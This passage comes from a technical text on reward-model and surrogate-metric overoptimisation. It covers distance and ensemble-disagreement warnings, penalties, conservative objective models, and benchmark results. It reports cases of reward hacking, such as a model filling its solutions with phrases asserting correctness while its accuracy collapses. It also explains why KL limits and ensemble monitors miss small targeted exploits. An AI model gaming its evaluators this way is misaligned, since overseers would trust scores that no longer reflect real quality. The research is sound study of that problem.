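A distance warning is useful only if the unfamiliar outputs are also the ones S gets wrong. It often gives false alarms, because S can extrapolate well. In the one-dimensional example, where M(z) = 2z − z², the training data are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.144. A test at the 1% level raises an alarm at 2.58 standard deviations, or z = 0.62. M is then 0.86, so the run has achieved only 43% of the possible improvement from 0.75 to 1. Increasing S continues to increase M until z = 1, which is 5.2 standard deviations from the mean. The distance grows at the same rate before and after that point, so it doesn't show where M peaks.

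KL can also grow through changes that affect neither score. Suppose a language model starts with British spelling in 1% of its answers and ends with it in all of them, but is otherwise unchanged. The KL is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than picking the best of 100 answers would produce. If neither S nor M depends on spelling, nothing has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues make the same point more generally, and add that a very small but targeted change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

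Those small changes are the more dangerous case, because they produce no alarm. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers exploit a fault in S, and training raises that share to 10% without changing anything else. The KL is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.10}{0.01}+0.9\ln\frac{0.90}{0.99}=0.14\text{ nats}$$

which is less than the 0.19 nats for picking the better of two answers. No sensible KL limit would stop this. A distance for single outputs would not necessarily help either, since the starting model already wrote such answers and they may look quite ordinary.

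The treatment example by Bastani and colleagues is more extreme, because the fitted line fails at a point where the data are as dense as elsewhere. Alavi and Williamson's searches made NISQA's scores wrong on most recordings, using changes so small that a distance computed on general features of the sound could easily miss them.

An engineer can measure how well distance tracks error. Each spot-check gives the error S − M and the distance for the same outputs, and plotting one against the other shows whether the error grows with distance for this surrogate and these features. If it does, the engineer can also use the plot to help choose a warning threshold. If it doesn't, the engineer needs different features or a different warning. The relation can change as the optimiser finds new faults in the surrogate, so the engineer needs to keep adding points to the plot throughout the run.

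Distance can also help a team choose which outputs to check. A team that can collect 200 human ratings might use 100 on a random sample and 100 on the most distant outputs. Ratings of the distant outputs show whether S still works where it has the least training data nearby, but the random sample is needed to find faults close to the training data. As with top-scored outputs, the team should record the two groups separately.

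## Disagreement within an ensemble of surrogates

To use an ensemble, the engineer trains several surrogates for the same metric, with different data samples or random starts, and measures how much their scores for each output differ. Unlike a distance measure, which shows how unfamiliar an output is, this method uses what the surrogates predict about it. Neither method needs new values of M during the run.

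Disagreement is a good warning of drift if the ensemble's members make different errors away from the training data, those errors show up as disagreement, and the optimiser doesn't end up at outputs that every member overrates. Experiments support the first condition fairly well and the second only in part, and the third often fails.

### Why members diverge away from the data

Training determines a surrogate's scores where there are data, but elsewhere they depend heavily on chance. Take the two-feature example again, where M = z₁ − z₂ and every training output has z₂ = 0. Any surrogate of the form z₁ + az₂ fits these data perfectly, so training never changes a from its random starting value. Suppose five ensemble members have a = 5, 2, 0, −1 and −3. They agree exactly on the training data, but at z₂ = 0.5 their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. Averaging their scores doesn't help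 much, since the average slope in z₂ is 0.6 when it should be −1. The disagreement does show that the data contain no information about z₂.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured this effect in reward models. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the text each copy learned from. They then fine-tuned every copy five times on human preferences, again changing only the seed. This gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. On a summarisation task, the 25 largest models (3 billion parameters) correctly predicted 71.4% of held-out preferences on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

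The reward models differed much more when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to pick the best of 64 summaries. A reward model scored its own pick 2.21 points above an average summary. The same pick scored 1.96 points above average under reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy, and 1.68 under those from other copies. Some of the difference between 2.21 and the other figures is ordinary selection error, but the difference between 1.96 and 1.68 comes from errors shared by reward models from the same pretrained copy. Two reward models from different copies picked the same summary 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two from the same copy. Reinforcement learning made the rankings diverge further, especially when the KL penalty was light.

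Members can also disagree far too little. In the one-dimensional example, M(z) = 2z − z². Suppose each member is a straight line fitted to its own 100 measurements of M between z = 0 and z = 0.5, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. At z = 1.5, the lines' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.05, but all of them are about 1.5 too high. As in the treatment example by Bastani and colleagues, fresh data can't correct this.

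### From disagreement to a flag

An engineer can turn disagreement into a flag in four steps:

1. Put the members' scores on a common scale.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the scores for each of a set of held-out outputs.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these values, such as the 99th.
4. During the run, flag current outputs above the threshold and compute M on them.

The held-out outputs need to be new to every member, because members usually agree more closely on data they were all trained on. The threshold is set so that about 1% of ordinary outputs exceed it. If 6% of 1,000 current outputs do, something has changed, and measuring M on those 60 will show whether the scores are wrong or merely uncertain.

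The share of flagged outputs is more informative than any single flag, because a small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of variance. If errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the measured variance for one output is 71% of its expected value with five members and still 47% with ten. A baseline on familiar data also matters, because ensemble members disagree even before optimisation. At that stage, two of the large reward models from different pretrained copies preferred different summaries in 22% of random pairs.

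The first step can mislead with reward models, because preference training uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 3 to every answer's score doesn't change the fit, so two members could rank all answers identically and still appear to disagree by 3 points. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this with a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each training pair close to zero. Another remedy is to compare the differences between answers' scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, did this with ten reward heads, which are separate scoring layers on one shared language model. The heads' scores for a preferred answer had a variance of more than 4 on average. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores also varied substantially across heads, so constant offsets could not explain the disagreement.

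Disagreement mostly measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in M itself. Suppose half of all listeners rate a certain kind of recording 5 and the other half rate it 1. With enough ratings, every member predicts 3 and the disagreement is close to zero, even though each rating is 2 points away. If each member predicts a noise variance vᵢ as well as a value mᵢ, the total variance is the average of the vᵢ plus the variance of the mᵢ.

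The remedy for a lack of data is to measure M on more outputs of that kind, while the remedy for noise is to collect more ratings of each output. When data are scarce, the two are hard to separate because noisy labels also make the members differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped a quarter of the training labels and found much higher variance within their ensembles, even before optimisation.

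### How much of the error shows up

Write each member's score as Sᵢ = M + eᵢ. Suppose every error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The sample variance s² of J scores equals half the average squared difference between pairs of scores. M cancels in each difference, and the expected value of (eᵢ − eⱼ)² is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\sigma^2(1-\rho),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{J}\;\ge\;\rho\sigma^2$$

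where ē is the error of the ensemble's mean score. (The lower bound applies when ρ isn't negative. Dividing by J instead of J − 1 when computing s² multiplies the expected disagreement by (J − 1)/J.)

The table applies this to five members. Its last column assumes normal errors and gives the chance that all five overrate a given output.

| Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean | All five overrate |
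|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00σ² | 0.20σ² | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.50σ² | 0.60σ² | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.10σ² | 0.92σ² | 35% |

At ρ = 0.9, disagreement captures only a tenth of the error variance. It is also smallest where the ensemble mean is least reliable. An engineer who sees the disagreement fall from 0.5 to 0.1 can't tell whether σ² has fallen or ρ has risen.

Adding members is a weak remedy for correlated errors. At ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the error variance by 40% relative to a single member, and no number of members can reduce it by more than 50%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models used as judges. Their average error had the same variance as that of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their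 errors were independent. The errors were correlated even though nobody had optimised anything against these judges.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that without further assumptions, no calculation on the scores can detect the part of the error that all members share. Suppose every member overrates recordings with a faint hiss by 0.5. Their scores are the same as they would be if listeners rated those recordings 0.5 higher and the members were right, so any statistic computed from the scores is also the same. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a spot-check.

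Spot-checks also make it possible to estimate ρ, by computing each member's error on the same outputs and correlating the errors. But noise in M biases the estimate upwards, because a rating that happens to be too low makes every member look too high at once. If τ² is the noise variance, it adds τ² to both the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair. With σ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and τ = 0.3, the measured correlation is

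$$\frac{0.02+0.09}{0.04+0.09}=0.85$$

Two independent measurements of M solve this problem. The engineer computes the first member's errors against one half of the listening panel and the second member's against the other half. The noise in the two halves is unrelated, so it drops out of the covariance. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true error variance of the mean was 0.625. A single measurement of M with noise variance 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two measurements gave 0.623.

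Replacing the panel halves with two other learned judges is riskier. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation between them of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor substitute for M on the open-ended prompts.

### What the optimiser finds

The formulas above describe typical outputs, but an optimiser looks for unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for a search that scores K candidates with the ensemble mean and keeps the best. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and assume its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For any t > 0,

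$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \bar e_k\big]\le\frac1t\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\bar e_k}\big]\le\frac{\ln K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K/v), where it equals √(2v ln K). The ensemble therefore overrates the winner by at most this much on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The winner's true score also falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount, because the winner had the higher ensemble score and so the shortfall in M can't exceed the difference between the two candidates' errors.

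The correlation between errors affects the result through v. In the earlier example with 1,000 equally good candidates and σ = 0.2, the candidate chosen using a single surrogate was overrated by about 0.65. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces this to 0.29, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.62.

These guarantees extend to a search that adapts, provided the errors stay as small and as well centred as before, given everything the search has already seen. Drift violates that condition, so the guarantees cover selection error better than they cover a long training run. They are also hard to use in practice. Afrin and Shihab derived a version that estimates v from checks against M, but it gave no useful limit with 80 prompts, and they estimate that it would need roughly 100,000 pairs of outputs.

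Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran the long optimisation that such bounds don't cover. They trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, using as the reward the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then much later collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had filled up with phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion.

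Averaging the reward over four evaluators from different families (the model itself and frozen versions of Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral) made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The model had found templates that most of the evaluators rated as correct. Different developers had built these evaluators, so a common pretrained model can't explain their shared weakness.

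Eisenstein and colleagues found shared errors even across separately pretrained reward models. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble of five, about 50% of answers were lists, and the share was similar for three of the five members used alone. When summarisation models were trained on human preferences, their summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. When the models were trained for factual accuracy, their summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, which is an easy way to avoid false statements. Nobody collected human ratings of these outputs, so some of the changes may be harmless, but they show that the members extrapolated in the same direction, far beyond the preference data.

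### Disagreement as a penalty

An engineer can also build disagreement into the score that the optimiser maximises. The mean of the members' predictions ignores disagreement, while the minimum uses the most pessimistic member for each output. The score can also be the mean minus k standard deviations. For example, if five members predict listeners' ratings of three recordings, these three rules can each rank a different recording highest, with k = 1 in the third rule.

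| Recording | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 1 s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4, 4.3, 4.2, 4.1, 2.0 | **3.80** | 2.0 | 2.79 |
| B | 3.2, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.0 | 3.10 | **3.0** | 3.03 |
| C | 3.8, 3.8, 3.7, 3.7, 2.9 | 3.58 | 2.9 | **3.20** |

The choice of k matters as much as the choice of rule. The penalised mean selects A with k = 0.25 and B with k = 2. If the one low score for A is a mistake, A is the best recording, and both the minimum and the penalised mean with k = 2 reject it. If all five members give another recording, D, a score of 4.5 but listeners would rate it 1.5, every rule still selects D.

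Coste and colleagues say that optimising the minimum won't lead to overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward, M. This condition guarantees only that the minimum never exceeds M. The minimum could still rise from 1 to 2 while M falls from 4 to 3, which is overoptimisation. Taking the minimum does stop a single faulty member from making a bad output look good.

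Their experiment used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the same 46,000 prompts, with different random initialisations of the scoring layer and different data orders. They compared the mean of the members' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, with and without the flipped labels.

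With a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and best-of-n selection up to n = 12,500, all three ensemble scores beat the average single reward model. The gain in final gold score was about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the decline in gold score but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to prevent the decline, which limited its improvement.

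Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance within the ensemble during reinforcement learning. With clean labels, it nearly tripled when they optimised the mean, which is the kind of rise a disagreement monitor is meant to detect. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5 times when they optimised the mean but only 20% when they added the variance penalty. Part of that difference is real protection against overoptimisation. However, an optimiser penalised for disagreement will avoid it whether or not the remaining outputs are good, so low disagreement becomes much weaker evidence that the surrogates still track the true metric. A team that uses the penalty should keep a few surrogates, preferably with different pretraining, out of the reward and use those for monitoring.

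Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference data. They used a larger T5 reward model as the judge and varied the KL penalty, with a weaker penalty allowing more optimisation. The table gives the judge's score for dialogue answers when the reward came from their smallest reward models (220 million parameters).

| Reward | KL penalty 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
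| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Using ensemble members with different pretraining delayed the decline and made it much smaller, but the score still fell from 1.75 to 1.22. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining lost nearly all of its gain. With the largest reward models, the scores of both kinds of ensemble were still rising at the weakest penalty tested. The judge may make all of these results look better than they are, because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that was not trained on those data, showed more overoptimisation.

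The difference between the two studies may come from their labels. In the gold-model design, the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so any bias in them counts as truth. Human preference data can contain biases and gaps that every ensemble member learns.

In Eisenstein and colleagues' selection experiment, whether the reward models in an ensemble shared pretraining mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. When the best of 64 summaries was chosen using the largest reward models, it beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean of five that shared pretraining, and 90.0% with the mean of five with different pretraining. For the five with different pretraining, using the minimum score gave 88.3% and using the mean minus one standard deviation gave 89.5%. These more cautious rules were slightly better than the mean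 only with the smallest reward models.

Afrin and Shihab found no clear difference between the rules either. They took 32 attempts by a very small language model at each of 120 mathematics problems and used five reward models to choose one attempt per problem. The mean chose a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and the minimum and the penalised mean each chose one for 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%. Using all five reward models improved on the average single model by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

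Banerjee and colleagues instead multiplied the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of their ten heads' scores, so the language model could move freely only where the heads agreed. They trained GPT-2 80 times this way and 80 times with an ordinary KL penalty. A larger reward model rated 29% of the ordinary runs below the starting model, but only 5% of the variance-weighted ones. The average scores, 0.31 and 0.34, did not differ significantly.

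Some of this safety may come from a stronger KL penalty rather than from disagreement. The ordinary runs used a multiplier of 1, while the heads' variance averaged more than 4 on benchmark answers, so the variance-weighted runs probably had a much stronger penalty overall. Comparing the two methods at equal average strength would settle the question. Other experiments derived the variance from a language model's estimate of the range of ratings a diverse population might give. This variance measures noise in M, and penalising it steers the model towards uncontroversial answers. The true score in those tests was the midpoint of the same range, so the reward was right on average by design and the tests could not show drift.

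The minimum can also work without reward models. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split a preference dataset into separate parts and trained one language model directly on each (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*). Their method, PEPO, favours an answer only if every model gives it a reasonable probability. They prove that, for finite sets of prompts and answers, PEPO can compete with any model whose usual answers the data cover well, even if other answers are missing from the data.

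The proof requires enough ensemble members for the minimum of their estimates to be pessimistic almost everywhere. For one prompt with ten possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 27 members. In practice, two or three were enough to keep quality from falling during training. With the standard method, quality rose for a few epochs and then dropped. For two of the models tested, adding more members made the results worse because each member learned from a smaller share of the data.

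### Choosing what to label by disagreement

Disagreement could also help choose which outputs to measure with M next, on the theory that the members have most to learn where they differ. There is little evidence that this works. Afrin and Shihab report that in a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, choosing data by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the actual error, perhaps because all the members came from the same language model.

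Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot with three rounds of preference training, choosing prompts either for high ensemble disagreement or at random. A separate judge scored the model trained on high-disagreement prompts higher with each of three random seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average difference was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive. With three seeds, their exact test could not have given a two-sided p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. The labels came from the ensemble's mean, so the new data could not correct an error that all the members shared.

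In spot-checks, flagged outputs should therefore supplement a random sample, as distant outputs do, and not replace it.

### What an ensemble costs

Five full surrogates take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. That is manageable for a small speech-quality network but demanding for a large reward model. Different pretraining, the most useful kind of diversity in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, takes far more computing still, because it means training each language model from scratch. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four and usually little from four to five, so very large ensembles are hard to justify.

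An ensemble needs less compute and memory if its members share one network, the backbone, and each adds only a small scoring layer, or head. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses this design and takes the minimum of the heads' scores. Banerjee and colleagues took 51 hours to train one full reward model on four processors, and 7 hours to train ten heads on a frozen backbone. The ten-head model occupied 9.34 gigabytes, whereas ten full models would need roughly 90. A single pass through the network produces all ten scores.

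Sharing a frozen backbone makes the ensemble less diverse. If the backbone's features don't register a faint hiss, no head can penalise it, and the heads will agree on every hissy recording. Fitting a linear head to preferences is also a convex problem, so different heads can't settle in separate local optima. With enough training, heads fitted to the same data would converge on the same scores wherever the data determine them. Banerjee and colleagues trained their heads for only half a pass through the data, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from unfinished training rather than gaps in the data.

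As a compromise, each member can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices added throughout a shared network, so that it can change the features as well as the final score. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters protected against reward hacking better than ensembles of heads. The members still start from the same pretrained model, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that the adapters require extra memory and computation.

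The team might gain more by spending the same budget on M. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, adding three evaluators didn't prevent the collapse in accuracy. Giving the single evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented it, with only a slight decline late in training, and giving it the answer for 10% kept accuracy stable.

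## Training surrogates to score unfamiliar outputs low

Lyu and colleagues designed their ranking method for offline optimisation, where a team has only records of past designs and can't compute M until the run is over. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), describes this setting as active learning (choosing which new measurements to make) with zero rounds of measurement. The team therefore can't spot-check the surrogate or retrain it on new values of M during the run. Distance and ensemble disagreement can still warn of drift, but the team can't check the warning by measuring M until the run ends.

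The engineer can also try to prevent drift by training the surrogate to give low scores to outputs the data do not support, so that raising S no longer leads far from the data. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores, or penalising their variance, lowers the score only where the members disagree. The methods below lower S directly, so they can also act on errors that every member of an ensemble would share.

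### Conservative objective models

The best-known method comes from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*. Each training step of a conservative objective model, or COM, has four parts:

1. Take a design from the data and follow the gradient of the current S upwards for 50 steps. This gives a design that an optimiser could reach and that S may overrate.
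2. Lower S at that design.
3. Raise S on the recorded designs by a matching amount, because otherwise S would sink everywhere.
4. Fit S to the recorded values of M as usual.

All of this fits in one loss. If μ is the distribution of designs that the search finds and D is the data, training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}[S(z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[S(z)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[(S(z)-M(z))^2\big]$$

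where α is the weight of the penalty. The search has to run again at every step, because lowering S in one place can leave a new peak somewhere else. Once training is finished, the real optimisation starts from the best recorded design and takes the same number of gradient steps, 50. The match is deliberate, since training has lowered S only at designs within reach of 50 steps.

A good value of α depends on the scale of M, so Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically. They rescale the recorded values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then set a limit c on the gap between the two averages in the penalty. The program raises α while the gap exceeds c and lowers it while the gap is smaller. They used c = 0.5 for all their tasks with continuous designs and c = 2.0 for all their tasks with discrete designs, such as DNA sequences.

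(The algorithm printed in the article leaves out the ½ in front of the squared error, which makes the same α half as strong. Anyone copying a fixed α should check which version it belongs to.)

### The penalty in one dimension

The earlier straight-line fit to M(z) = 2z − z², with data spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, shows what α does. If the search always finds z = 1, the loss is half the mean squared error plus α times the difference between S(1) and the mean of S on the data.

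The mean of z on the data is 0.25, so for a line of slope b that difference is 0.75b. The variance of z is 1/48, so moving the slope away from its best-fitting value of 1.5 adds (b − 1.5)²/96 to half the squared error. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

$$\frac{b-1.5}{48}+0.75\,\alpha=0,\qquad b=1.5-36\,\alpha$$

The line still passes through the average of the data, which is 0.42 at z = 0.25.

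| α | Slope of S | S(0.5) | S(1) | S(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 1.54 | 3.04 |
| 0.01 | 1.14 | 0.70 | 1.27 | 2.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | −0.30 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.11 |
| True metric M | | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At α = 0.02, the penalty protects only the range of designs that the search visited. S(1) and M(1) are both about 1.00, but S(2) is 1.78 while M(2) is 0. The slope of S at z = 1 is also still positive, so only the limit on the number of steps stops the optimiser there.

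No value of α makes this line safe at z = 2 and still useful at z = 0.5. Bringing S(2) down to 0 requires α above 0.048, but above 0.042 the slope is negative and the optimiser moves from 0.5 towards z = 0, where M is also 0. A neural network is more flexible than a line because it can bend, but the search must still go far enough to show where it should bend.

The penalty also costs accuracy on the data. At α = 0.02 the typical error there is 0.11, up from 0.02 without a penalty.

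The penalty can do more harm to a more accurate surrogate, because it lowers every high score the search finds, whether or not the score is correct. Suppose S is a quadratic instead of a line. Without a penalty, it matches M exactly and the optimiser finds the true peak. With α at 0.001, a twentieth of what the line needed, S(1) falls to 0.13 and the peak of S moves to z = 0.54. M is 0.78 there, so the penalty has blocked almost all of the available improvement from 0.75 to 1.

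Limiting the gap, as Trabucco and colleagues do, reduces this but doesn't remove it. M has a standard deviation of 0.22 on the data, and M(1) is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. A limit of c = 0.5 gives the line a slope of 0.14 and S(1) = 0.53. The line still slopes in the right direction, but it understates M(1) by nearly half.

### What the lower bound guarantees

Trabucco and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, S does not overrate the designs found by the search on average:

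$$\mathbb{E}[S(z_T)]\le\mathbb{E}[M(z_T)]$$

where z_T is the result of T gradient steps from a design in the data. This is useful because a lower bound turns a high S into evidence. If S at the final design is below M there, and also above the recorded M of the starting design, then M has really improved.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- M can't change faster than some fixed rate, and S can be considerably steeper than M.
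- The network trains as if it were linear in its weights, a standard approximation for very wide networks.
- The search includes random noise, so that it could in principle reach any design.

The proof tracks how one training step changes S at a design z″. The penalty lowers S(z″) in proportion to how strongly training at the searched designs affects it, and raises it in proportion to how strongly training on the data does. The penalty therefore lowers the scores of designs that resemble the searched designs more than the data, and a larger α lowers them faster.

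The article's abstract and introduction slightly overstate this result by describing S as a lower bound on unfamiliar designs near the data. The bound holds only for the average. If S overrates half of the searched designs by 1 and underrates the other half by 1.5, the bound still holds, but a team that tests the designs with the highest S will mostly test overrated ones. The average also covers starting points throughout the data, while the real optimisation starts from the best recorded design. For that design, the bound has an extra term that grows with the steepness of S and with the distance from the other searched designs. The bound also requires α to be "sufficiently large", which nobody can check without M.

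### The benchmark

The tests used seven tasks from *Design-Bench* (2022), a suite the same four researchers built because the field had no standard way to compare methods. Four tasks have continuous designs: the composition of a superconductor, the bodies of two simulated robots (Ant and D'Kitty), and the 5,126 weights of a network that controls a hopping robot. The other three have discrete designs: a fluorescent protein and two kinds of DNA sequence. Each method received a fixed dataset and proposed 128 designs, which the researchers scored with M. They repeated this eight times.

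When methods were scored by the best of the 128 designs, COMs had an average normalised score of 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble, 0.829 for the minimum of an ensemble and 0.750 for a single ordinary surrogate. COMs were also much less sensitive to the number of gradient steps. With an ordinary surrogate, M rose at first and then dropped as the steps continued, whereas with COMs it stayed high.

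Picking the best of 128 designs requires evaluating M for all of them, though, so the median is more relevant to a team that can test only one or two.

| Task | Best design in the data | Ordinary surrogate | Ensemble minimum | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.497 |
| DNA, ribosome loading | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.608 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.386 |
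| Ant robot | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.885 |
| Hopper controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.375 |

(All but the first column of scores are medians of 128 proposed designs. The protein task separates the methods poorly: the best designs of eight of the ten scored 0.864 or 0.865.)

On the three robot tasks, the ordinary surrogate led the optimiser to designs far worse than the ones it started from, and COMs prevented most of the damage. On DNA binding and the superconductor, the ordinary surrogate extrapolated well, and the penalty kept the optimiser from designs that were in fact better. The one-dimensional example showed the same tradeoff. Even with the penalty, the median design was worse than the best recorded one on three of the six tasks, so a team that tested a single proposal from COMs could easily have done better by keeping its best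 recorded design.

COMs' lead also shrinks from 16% to 3% when methods are compared by the median rather than the best of 128. By the median, COMs averaged 0.590 over all seven tasks, and the next method, a generative one, averaged 0.574.

In the superconductor, protein and ribosome tasks, the "true" metric M was itself a learned model (a random forest, a transformer and a convolutional network, respectively), because the designs would not be synthesised. High scores on these tasks may therefore partly reflect errors in M.

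The basic idea is still in use. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) added the same penalty to a quantum-circuit surrogate and found that it consistently improved the balance between the quality and novelty of the designs. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still lists conservative penalties among the main ways to fit a surrogate for this purpose, but now alongside many others, including ranking losses. The size of the 2021 lead is much less certain, because it was measured against the methods of the time, and Kim and colleagues put more robust and realistic benchmarks first among the field's open problems. *ROOT* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that all such penalties remain limited by how few data there are. A penalty can keep the optimiser away from unfamiliar designs, but it adds no information about which of them are good.

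Kim and colleagues distinguish methods that make the surrogate more robust, such as COMs, from generative methods, which learn what plausible designs look like and sample new ones. The two can be combined, and S then needs less pessimism because the generative model restricts where the optimiser goes. In the 2021 tests, however, the generative methods did very badly on the hopping robot, probably because plausible settings of its 5,126 weights are hard to model.

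### Smoothness and sensitivity

COMs train the surrogate to score unfamiliar outputs low. *RoMA* (2021) instead tries to make the surrogate less erratic, first by training it with Gaussian smoothing, then by adjusting it throughout the optimisation so that it stays smooth around each intermediate design.

Smoothing nearly removes the ripple in the earlier surrogate, S(z) = M(z) + 0.01 sin(1000z). Averaging S(z) over random shifts of z with standard deviation 0.005 shrinks the ripple by a factor of more than 200,000 and changes M by only a constant 0.000025, so the slope is right again almost everywhere. The same smoothing leaves the straight-line surrogate unchanged, because a line is already as smooth as possible. Smoothing therefore removes narrow false peaks but does not correct a broad trend that continues past the point where M turns.

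A smoothness constraint did not prevent drift in Quality-Net either. Trabucco and colleagues add that smoothness may not help when M itself is not smooth. Kim and colleagues point out that this is the case in protein design, where changing one amino acid can abruptly change a protein's properties.

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, penalise sensitivity to the weights of the surrogate instead of its inputs. Their reasoning is that if a slightly different set of weights would give very different predictions, the data have not really settled what S should be. Let w be the weights, γ a random change to them and S̄ the mean of S over the data. The penalty is the probability of a noticeable change,

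$$\Pr_{\gamma}\big(\,|\bar S_{w+\gamma}-\bar S_w|\ge d\,\big)$$

for the most damaging distribution of γ within a set range. This probability has no usable gradient, so Dao and colleagues train a small network to predict whether a given γ will exceed the threshold d, and differentiate that. (It is a surrogate for a property of the surrogate.)

They present the method as a remedy for COMs protecting only locally, since the search used in training may not cover the places the optimiser will go. They report consistent gains when they add it to existing methods. However, the penalty measures changes in S only on the training data, so its effect elsewhere is indirect. It has no effect on a surrogate that is linear in its weights, because the change in S̄ then doesn't depend on w. It would not change the straight line, or the two-feature surrogate z₁ + 5z₂, whose faulty weight multiplies a feature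 that is zero throughout the data. Neural networks share weights between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the penalty can affect their scores on unfamiliar inputs, but the benefit depends on how much they share.

Another approach leaves S unchanged and restricts the optimiser. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) train a second network, a "source critic", to distinguish proposed designs from recorded ones, and limit how far apart its average scores for the two groups can be. They also encourage varied proposals, because maximising any score tends to produce near-copies of one design, which all fail if that design is overrated.

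### Reward models trained against attacks

The reward-model version of COMs is almost a direct translation. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, replace gradient ascent with best-of-n. For each prompt, they sample 64 answers and take the one that S scores highest, then lower its score relative to an ordinary answer while continuing to fit the human preferences:

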